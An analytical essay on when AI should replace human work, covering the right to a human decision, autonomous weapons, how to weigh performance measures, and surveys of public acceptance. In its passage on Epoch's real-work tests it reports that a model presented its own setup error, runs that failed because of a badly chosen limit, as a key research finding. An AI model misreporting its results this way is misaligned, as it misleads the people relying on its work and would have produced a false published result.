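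The accountability argument may count against machines that draft decisions for a human to sign, as well as machines that decide alone. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which a human referee would review and sign. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would let a referee sign 96 rulings in an eight-hour day instead of two or three. A referee working at that speed could be blamed for a bad ruling, but could hardly claim to have weighed the evidence.

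### Article 22

European law comes closest to adopting the accountability argument. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

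Much depends on the word "solely". Huq explains that official guidance requires human review to be meaningful, but the regulation does not define "meaningful". A reviewer might have to reconsider the whole case, or only check that the procedure was correct. Nevada's five-minute review might be enough to check the procedure, but probably not to reconsider the case.

Article 22 of the GDPR is still in force, but the European Union is revising the regulation. The European Commission proposed to move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states had dropped this change from an early compromise text. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council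 backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among the changes to the GDPR. But negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the change could still return.

### Huq's critique

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that no general justification for a right to a human decision succeeds. He reasons that nearly every automated decision already involves people to some degree, because they choose the machine's goals and training data. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a human to look at the case after the machine has classified it. Huq then asks what that human adds.

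Accuracy is a weak reason to keep a task human, because machines often make fewer errors on tasks that both can do. In domestic violence cases, according to research Huq cites, relying on a machine's forecasts could have cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 percent. Machines can distribute their errors unfairly between groups, but people can do this too.

Huq also rejects the claim that human decisions show people more respect. A claimant may have to expose personal failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks the claimant in minutes and may dislike them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. A criminal court can be as baffling to an untrained defendant as an algorithm. Some people may hope that a human will show mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy because it is discretionary.

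The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes such cases seriously but wants the law to encourage better machines rather than replace them with people. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made with sound data and to proper standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

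Huq's critique is convincing against a general right, but his alternative would not have helped Taylor much. A machine that is well calibrated over thousands of cases can still have the wrong record for one applicant, who needs a way to challenge it. That supports a right to appeal to a human, even if the machine makes the first decision. The argument still depends on performance, because a machine that could listen to Taylor and check her story might do as well.

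Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral element, which include many of those made in trials. He and Weizenbaum would both have kept human judges, but Huq's reason was a technical limit of the prediction tools of 2020. Language models can now at least produce arguments about moral questions, so his objection may weaken. Weizenbaum's objection was one of principle, so it would still apply.

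A right to a human decision could also gain acceptance without a conclusive philosophical defence. Shany (2023) finds that supporters who won recognition for new human rights in the past relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

### Decisions to kill

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that only someone who understands what it is to end a life should decide to kill. A soldier can recognise the target as a person and hold fire. When a machine fires because a target matches a profile, nobody has judged that this particular person should die. On this argument, such a killing violates the victim's dignity even if the victim is a lawful target whom a soldier would also have shot.

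The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether an approaching figure is armed. It feels no panic or desire for revenge, it can combine information from many sensors, and it could report crimes that soldiers might cover up. If Arkin is right, insisting on a human would mean more civilian deaths. Civilians would presumably prefer the lower chance of being killed, which is a serious problem for an argument based on the dignity of victims.

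Opponents can reply that Arkin's machine may never exist, because telling a surrendering soldier from one reaching for a weapon requires an understanding of human behaviour that an enemy will try to exploit. A second reply concerns the number of attacks rather than the machine's performance. Huq observes that removing humans makes it easier for a state to use its power, and suggests that keeping them involved might prevent a rapid growth in lethal drone use. If machines halved the unlawful deaths per attack but armies attacked three times as often, such deaths would rise by 50 percent. This reply holds even if Arkin is right about each attack, but it would fail if a treaty or a parliament limited the number of attacks.

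Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) applies Weizenbaum's rule to autonomous weapons: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule rules out a massacre by machine, but does not settle whether a machine may do what a soldier may lawfully do. Accountability is a firmer reason for caution, because a court cannot punish a machine for a war crime and may struggle to show that any commander intended it. Kuipers advised in 1976 that a human must be clearly responsible for whatever a computer does until somebody knows what it would mean for the computer to take responsibility, and that advice still seems right.

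### Who pays for the principle

The main objection to reserving tasks for humans is that other people suffer for it, through more errors, higher costs or no service at all. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the human choices that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. In therapy, reserving the work for humans may leave some people on a waiting list.

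Suppose that 1,000 people in a county need therapy and its therapists can treat 600. If machines are banned, the other 400 get no therapy. Without a ban, clinics might offer machines to those 400, but they might also move 300 of the other patients from therapists to machines to save money. Defenders of a ban can fairly cite the risk to those 300. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when the well-off get human service and everyone else gets an automated approximation. But a ban does not itself add therapists, so it helps the 400 only if it leads the government to fund more human care. Until then, they would be better off under a rule that let machines treat people on the waiting list.

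For official decisions, the usual compromise is to let a machine recommend and a human decide. This can add errors. If the machine gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and a reviewer overturns four of those and eight that were right, the total rises to 14 errors. A reviewer who overturns nothing adds no errors but leaves every decision to the machine. Letting people appeal when they can point to something the machine missed would probably correct mistakes like Taylor's while overturning fewer correct decisions.

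Defenders of the accountability argument can also openly accept the extra errors. American courts often exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, so the law already gives up some accuracy for the sake of a principle. Whether it is fair to accept more errors depends partly on who makes that choice. Article 22 lets a person accept an automated decision by explicit consent, whereas the Illinois act makes the choice for every patient in the state. A right to a human decision that people can waive is easier to defend for therapy or a loan application, where the person who insists on a human bears most of the consequences. It does not help the target of a weapon, and it suits criminal sentencing poorly because the public also has an interest in whether the sentence is right.

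## What "better" consists of and how it is measured

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors listed eleven abilities and said whether people or machines were better at each. The Fitts list became the usual starting point for dividing work between people and machines, as de Winter and Dodou explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011).

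| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
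| Reasoning inductively, from examples to general rules | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than a literal reading of their list, which implies that machines should do whatever they do better and people should do the rest. They wrote only about the machines of 1951 and said they could not foresee what later ones would do. Machines have since overtaken people at several abilities in the list's left-hand column, most obviously storing information.

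Some critics objected to comparing people with machines. Jordan argued in 1963 that if designers describe people in the terms they use for machines, they will always conclude that a machine could replace a person. He wanted designers to look at how people and machines complement each other. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that neither people nor computers have fixed strengths, because automating one task changes the work that people still do, often in ways nobody expected. They advised designers to stop asking who does what. Fitts later called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

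Designers can't really follow Dekker and Woods's advice, since somebody has to decide who does each task. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple and roughly accurate description of what gets automated. But they accept that it leaves out safety, job satisfaction and learning, and that it doesn't help assign tasks that people and machines do equally well. The list also compares general abilities, whereas someone deciding about a particular task has to compare results, usually several of them.

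### The dimensions of performance

The usual measure is average quality, such as the share of scans that a reader classifies correctly. Even this is hard to measure, because somebody has to supply the correct answers. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Andrew Ng describes factory software that classifies defects, where human experts disagree about whether a mark is a scratch. If an inspector agrees with the official labels 90 percent of the time and a machine agrees 91 percent of the time, the machine scores higher, but it may only have learned the habits of whoever wrote the labels.

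The severity and distribution of errors also matter. Two readers can have the same average accuracy even though one raises false alarms and the other misses cancers, or one makes most of its errors on a single group of patients.

Speed, availability and, on a fixed budget, cost can outweigh quality. A hospital treating an emergency patient at three in the morning may get more use from a machine translation in seconds than from an excellent interpreter who arrives at nine. Or suppose a clinic can afford to give 1,000 people a test that detects 90 percent of cases of a disease, or 2,000 people a test that detects 70 percent. If one person in 100 has the disease, the better test finds nine cases and the worse one finds 14.

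Consistency means getting the same result from the same case. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average score could be anywhere between 62.5 and 92.5 percent, depending on how often it got the other questions right. Inconsistency has one benefit, because running the model again may expose a mistake, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks reliable.

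Averages also hide errors in rare cases. If one scan in 1,000 shows a rare tumour, a machine that misses every such tumour loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Ng cites rare conditions as one reason a hospital should not adopt a system merely because it beats radiologists on a test.

Explanation and accountability affect how many errors go uncorrected. A claimant who learns that an official refused a benefit because of a missing payslip can send the payslip, but a claimant who receives only a score doesn't know what to correct.

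Finally, a machine can change what people can do without it. The 1951 report warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and doubted that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Such effects are easy to miss because they appear later and in other work, as Ford found after its experienced engineers left.

### Dominance, weights and minimum standards

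A machine *dominates* a person at a task if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, so nobody has to decide how much each dimension matters. But dominance is rare, even between two machines. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Differences between machines and people are larger. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judges that a newer Claude model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

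Without dominance, the verdict depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Suppose a person makes an error in 4 percent of cases and each error does 1 unit of harm, while a machine makes an error in 2 percent of cases and each does 3 units. The expected harm per case is

- person: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04
- machine: 0.02 × 3 = 0.06

The machine errs half as often but does 50 percent more expected harm. If its errors were only 1.5 times as harmful as the person's, its expected harm would be 0.03 and it would be the better choice. The machine and the person would do equal expected harm if the machine's errors were exactly twice as harmful.

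When the harm is lost money, someone can check how much worse one error is than another. But if the person's typical error is an unnecessary biopsy and the machine's is a missed cancer, counting the machine's error as three times as bad is a judgment, and two doctors who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the person or the machine is better.

By contrast, no gain elsewhere can make up for failing a *minimum standard*. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark that gives a zero on its main measure to any piece of work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is. That makes sense for a court filing, which one invented case can ruin. Minimum standards can also protect people who would suffer from a machine's errors and get none of its benefits, like the cyclists in Lin's example.

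Whether a machine is good enough then depends on the standard it must meet. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI's work on a scale from 1 to 9. On about 65 percent of tasks, models from late 2025 reached 7, which meant a manager could use the work without editing it. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50 percent for tasks of any length. Two firms could therefore sensibly make opposite decisions from the same results if one needs passable work and the other needs superior work.

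Few people would apply a minimum standard strictly. A rule that allowed one dangerous error in 10,000 cases would rule out a machine that made 1.01, even if the machine prevented thousands of other injuries. The human may also fail the standard, in which case rejecting the machine leaves the task with someone who is no better. A minimum standard is most useful against harms that are hard to measure or that fall on people with no say in the decision, but even then someone should check whether the current worker would meet it.

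### Failures that happen together

Suppose an office has 1,000 clerks, each of whom fails to do the job on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On an average day ten clerks fail, and on the worst day of a typical year about 20 do. Now suppose one AI model does all 1,000 jobs, and on 1 percent of days it fails at all of them. The average is still ten failures a day, but on three or four days a year the office does no work.

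Which is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If every failure does the same harm, the two offices do equally well. But if an office can cover for up to 50 failures a day, the clerks' failures will almost never affect a customer, while each of the model's bad days will leave 950 jobs undone. Hospitals and payment systems are usually in this position, since they can cope with a few failures but not a total one.

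A less noticeable shared error can do more harm than a total breakdown, which is obvious and can be fixed everywhere with one repair. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants. If they err independently, a good applicant has about one chance in ten million of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, one good applicant in five is rejected by all ten. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their errors aren't independent, but ten recruiters still give an applicant more chances than one model does.

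Testing a machine on separate cases and averaging the results will not reveal this problem. A buyer would also have to find out how many others rely on the same model and what would take over if it failed. Keeping a different system or some trained staff in reserve reduces the risk, and the comparison should include the cost of that reserve.

### Which human to compare with

The machine might be compared with the average worker, the best one, the one it would replace, or whoever would actually be available. A machine that reads scans less accurately than a leading specialist may still be an improvement for a rural clinic where patients wait weeks for any reading.

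The result of a comparison also depends on the conditions under which the human works. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated versions of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right at least 80 percent of the time and the physicians about 20 percent, but the researchers did not let the physicians look anything up, which they could have done at work.

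Even with references, a generalist working alone on one of the journal's hardest cases is an unusual basis for comparison. In a hospital, that doctor would probably ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The study therefore can't show how large the system's lead would be in ordinary practice. The cases were also simulated, so neither the system nor the doctors had to examine a frightened patient who leaves things out.

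A machine can look much worse when it is held to a higher standard of comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. When the index launched, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent, and newer models have since overtaken it. A client who could only afford a beginner would presumably have accepted more of the agents' work.

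In most cases, a machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the task, because its errors would replace that person's. But this means a government that underfunds a service until people wait months for a rushed appointment lowers the standard a machine must beat. The machine may still be an improvement for those patients, but hiring more staff might help them more, and a comparison with the existing service leaves out that option.

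### Human-machine teams

The comparison can also include a person and a machine working together. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, simulated a firm that could assign tasks to people, machines or both, and found that the team could do worse than either alone, although many managers assume it is the safe choice.

The reason is that a team bears the costs of both the person and the machine. Suppose that for each dollar of output, a person costs the firm 50 cents and a machine costs 20 cents. The firm then keeps 50 cents with a person, 80 cents with a machine, and 30 cents with a team. The firm also pays a penalty when quality falls too far below perfect. In the simplified example below, quality runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty is half the shortfall if the shortfall is 0.2 or more.

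| | Quality | Output after costs | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Machine alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Team that averages the two | 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.225 | −0.06 |
| Team 50 percent better than the person | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

A human-machine team can be the best choice or the worst, depending on whether working together raises quality or only averages it. In Zanardelli's simulations of difficult tasks, teams that raised quality by working together had an average net value of up to 0.22, compared with 0.08 for people alone and 0.03 for machines alone. On easy and moderately difficult tasks, the machine alone usually did best. These results follow from assumptions about costs and quality, not from observations of firms, but they show that adding a human to a task requires the same evidence as removing one.

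A better machine can also make the person working with it less careful. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a theoretical model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, in which people put in less effort when they can rely on the machine. Suppose an AI system gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and an attentive reviewer catches eight of the errors, leaving two. An improved system gets five wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches two, leaving three. Tested alone, the improved system makes half as many errors, but the team using it makes 50 percent more. Athey concludes that an organisation may sometimes do better to leave people in charge even when the AI makes better decisions, because having authority keeps them paying attention.

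### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Radiologists in Sweden have shown that people and AI can work well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. It replaced some second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

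| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to earlier results from the same trial. Detection improved across age groups and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening with AI detected 71.1 percent of cancers, compared with 60 percent for the standard method, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Screening with AI thus comes close to dominance on the dimensions that the trial measured.

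The weakest of these results is the one that matters most to patients, the number of cancers that screening failed to catch in time and that appeared between screenings. There were 12 percent fewer of these with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was not more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they succeeded, but they did not show that it was better.

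The detection rate counts every cancer found as a success, even if finding it harms the woman. Detected cancers and cancers that appeared later make up the total, so the percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI and 5.0 when they did not. That is about 1.4 more, yet only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early helps a woman if they would have become dangerous, but harms her if they never would have, because she gets treatment she did not need. Only a much longer study that counted advanced cancers and deaths could separate the benefit from the harm.

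### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

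That did not mean the models could do 65 percent of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, and presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who did not check the setup would have published a false result, so such an error can make the rest of the work worthless.

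Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Zvi notes in *AI #195*, a weekly AI newsletter, that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's benchmark index. On the real tasks, however, Astra scored 65 percent and Fable 82 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the verdict on that task depended on whether they were compared with an employee or a contractor.

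Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Many compare models with earlier AI rather than with people, most contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. In the researchers' own tests, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at ones that required judgment.

Epoch's test is limited to a few tasks at one organisation, and the people who set the standard also judged whether the machines met it, which may matter for something like the house style of a chart. The test may also understate what machines can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Averaging only the tasks that machines have not yet taken over makes them look less capable than they are. Still, the benchmark index showed no difference between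 the two November models, so a firm that relied on it alone would have missed a large difference in how well they did work like Epoch's.

### Lost skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

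If the software caused the whole fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. But this was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have been busier or chosen to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get used to waiting for a marker on the screen.

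The possibility that doctors lose skill by relying on the software changes how a hospital should judge it. Suppose doctors use it in half of their examinations and, in the other half, find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients than before. The software then has to raise detection by 6 points where they use it just to keep the overall rate the same. If they use it in 80 percent of examinations, 1.5 points is enough. A hospital that introduces the software in only some of its rooms to be cautious could therefore do more harm than one that uses it everywhere, as long as the software keeps working. A trial that compared examinations with and without the software after its introduction would count the doctors' lost skill as a benefit of using it.

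### Who chooses the weights

Developers usually choose the first measures that the public sees. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a benchmark of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. Epoch's results came out the same day and showed Fable leading by 17 points. Both results can be accurate, because the tests contain different tasks, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise the one that favoured its model. The comparison was also uneven. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used.

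Buyers, professional associations and regulators have interests that can affect how they weight each measure of performance. A hospital pays for radiologists' time and may never hear about a missed cancer that is found two years later in another town, so it is likely to give too much weight to workload and too little to missed cancers. A radiologists' association will tend to stress unusual cases and the need for explanation. Both matter, but stressing them also protects its members' jobs. A regulator can expect more blame for approving a machine that kills someone than for delaying one that would have saved people, and may weight the evidence accordingly. Patients suffer most of the consequences of errors but rarely choose the weights.

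One safeguard is to publish the results on each dimension separately, so that people with different priorities can judge for themselves. Another is to fix the main measure before seeing any results, as Gommers and colleagues did. This stops researchers from picking whichever measure favours the machine, but it does not make the choice neutral. Their 20 percent margin meant that AI could have passed the test with up to about 35 more cancers diagnosed between screenings per 100,000 women. The women would have borne that risk, while the screening programme would have saved radiologists' time, so there is a good case for asking women who attend screening what margin they would accept.

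## Whether public acceptance follows performance

People can reject a machine even when it does a task better than a person and saves its owner money. Customers can go elsewhere, staff can decline to use it, voters can press officials to drop it, and regulators can ban it. Public pressure led Flint to stop using a pipe-finding tool that worked well, and Illinois banned machines from providing therapy regardless of their results.

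Whether the public accepts a replacement is a separate question from whether it is profitable, although the two overlap. If customers leave because a firm automates, its sales fall. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, cites a warning by James Riley of Harvard Business School that in some industries "cheaper and faster" can lower what a product is worth to customers. But a ban or a protest can also stop a replacement that customers would have been willing to pay for.

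Workers can also block a machine covertly. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, half of them executives, in which 29 percent of employees admitted sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The figure is probably too high. Writer, a company that sells AI tools, helped run the survey, and the survey counted pasting company secrets into public chatbots as sabotage, though that looks more like careless enthusiasm for AI. But some employees deliberately produced poor work to make the AI look ineffective, and a firm testing the AI would record that as the AI's failure.

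People's reluctance to rely on AI can lower performance even when they mean no harm. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. When workers knew that their evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse.

### Friis and Riley's survey

The most direct evidence on whether acceptance follows performance comes from *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper by Riley and his colleague Simon Friis. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes. Each participant rated ten randomly chosen occupations, so each occupation got about 25 ratings. Participants first said whether AI should take over an occupation's core tasks given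 what it can do now, then answered again imagining AI that outperformed people at those tasks at a much lower cost.

With current AI, a majority supported automation in 30 percent of occupations, or about 280. With the better and cheaper AI, the share rose to 58 percent, or about 550. In the roughly 270 additional occupations, much of the resistance was based on AI's performance. Clerical work and data entry are typical of what people were willing to hand over. People were already willing to let machines do more of the work of cashiers and conveyor operators than the machines could do.

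Friis and Riley measured objections of principle separately, using seven statements, such as that a job "should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for each occupation. Downes, Cranefield and Wu explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026) that an occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval around its average score lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12 percent of occupations met this test, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

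Even with the better and cheaper AI, 42 percent of occupations still lacked majority support. If these include all the repugnant occupations, about 280 others, or 30 percent of all occupations, had neither majority support nor a clear moral objection.

Part of the gap comes from the small number of ratings. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, the interval with 25 ratings extends about 0.7 either side of the average, so an occupation needs an average above 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 100 ratings, an average above 4.4 would be enough. An occupation that averages 4.5 would therefore be "ambivalent" in a survey of this size and "repugnant" in a larger one, even if people's opinions were the same. The 12 percent is best read as the share of occupations where the objection is strong enough to show up in a small sample.

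Other occupations in the gap probably divide the public. Some people may see nothing wrong with a machine doing the work but oppose the change because it would put people out of a job. Better performance would not remove that objection, so it is principle-based by the definition used earlier. Generous compensation for the workers might remove it, but would not sway someone who thinks a machine should never look after a child. The survey doesn't show how common each reason is.

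It also can't show whether quality or price changed people's minds, because both improved in the second question. And it doesn't show how much better a machine has to be for people to accept it. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment registered in 2026, is designed to ask roughly 1,500 Americans what improvement they would require before accepting AI judges or autonomous weapons.

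*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why acceptance doesn't simply rise with performance. The study asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together predicted 91 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Better performance should increase benefit and reduce risk, but it doesn't make some uses any less dishonest, such as having a chatbot write someone's love letters.

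Acceptance of AI can also vary between tasks in the same area of work. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered AI either for checking that others followed moral rules or for making moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 47 for checking and 34 for deciding. Participants who considered checking were about twice as likely to mention AI's lack of ulterior motives. Ratings of whole occupations miss such distinctions. People might object less to an AI that verifies that a court followed its own procedure than to one described only as a judge's assistant.

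### Job interviews with a machine

Surveys about imaginary machines may be a poor guide to what people do when they meet a real one. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. A computer assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI agent that interviewed them by phone. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview and decided whether to make an offer. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get one.

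Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* gives the detailed results:

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The difference may be because the AI covered more topics in a typical interview, nine compared with five for a human. The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they might instead have judged those applicants more leniently. That is less likely, because if they had let in weaker candidates, more of the new employees should have dropped out early, and they didn't.

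Asked to predict the results, 61 percent of the recruiters thought the AI's interviews would be worse than human ones, and 48 percent thought fewer of its applicants would stay in the job, while 13 percent thought more would. The applicants showed little sign of minding the AI. They were about as likely to accept an offer after an AI interview as after a human one and gave the firm similar ratings, although they found the conversation with the AI less natural. After an AI interview, 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent after a human one. Only 14 percent of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so these ratings may not be typical.

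A third group of applicants could choose their interviewer, and 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the AI. Even among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 percent picked the AI.

Applicants' 78 percent preference for the AI is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because the AI was also more convenient. It could interview an applicant immediately, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. If applicants were slow to choose, the AI agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. At recruitment centres, where recruiters asked applicants in person, 69 percent chose the AI, compared with 82 percent of those who applied remotely. Since 69 percent is still a large majority, convenience and the phone call probably don't explain the whole preference.

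Applicants may also have chosen whichever interviewer they thought would help them. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower scores on the language and analytical tests. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* treats the choice as strategic and as revealing something about the applicant. An employer who learned to draw inferences from the choice could penalise applicants for choosing the AI, and the share choosing it would then fall, even if people liked it just as much.

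When applicants had no choice of interviewer, only about 5 percent ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. But 22 percent of those with a choice picked a human. Most people who would have preferred a human seem to have put up with the AI when a job depended on it, so a firm that counted only refusals would overestimate how many applicants accepted the AI willingly.

The applicants were also an unusual group. Most were in their twenties, and all were applying for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines at roughly $280 to $435 a month. The interviews were short and followed a script. An experienced manager who uses an interview to decide whether to trust a future boss may feel differently. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, adds that the finding of no loss in productivity rests on the subset of new employees with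 performance records. It also points out that the experiment involved a single recruitment company. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at that company.)

Above all, applicants could not choose to have a machine make the hiring decision. The AI agent told them at the start of the call that a human would decide. The experiment therefore shows that these applicants would accept a machine to gather information, but not whether they would have accepted one that decided whether to hire them.

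### What people would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked about a wider range of tasks, from booking travel to coping with distress. Their 289 participants were American adults who had used AI. Each considered one task from each of nine areas of life and work, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it.

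| | None of the task | The entire task |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Communication | not given | 25.3% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The question stipulated that the AI could do the whole task, so doubts about its ability should not have held people back. In 85 percent of answers, they still wanted to do at least part of the task themselves, in some cases because they feared life would be less fulfilling if a machine did it for them. That concern matters a good deal for writing a story or learning a language, but it barely arises when a firm replaces a claims handler.

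Trust predicted the answers best. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust in the AI went with almost half a point more automation, after allowing for other differences. Each extra point of expected savings went with less than a tenth of a point more. This fits the idea that acceptance follows performance, if performance means what people believe about the machine. It doesn't prove that trust comes first, because people who want to be rid of a chore have a reason to trust a machine that will do it.

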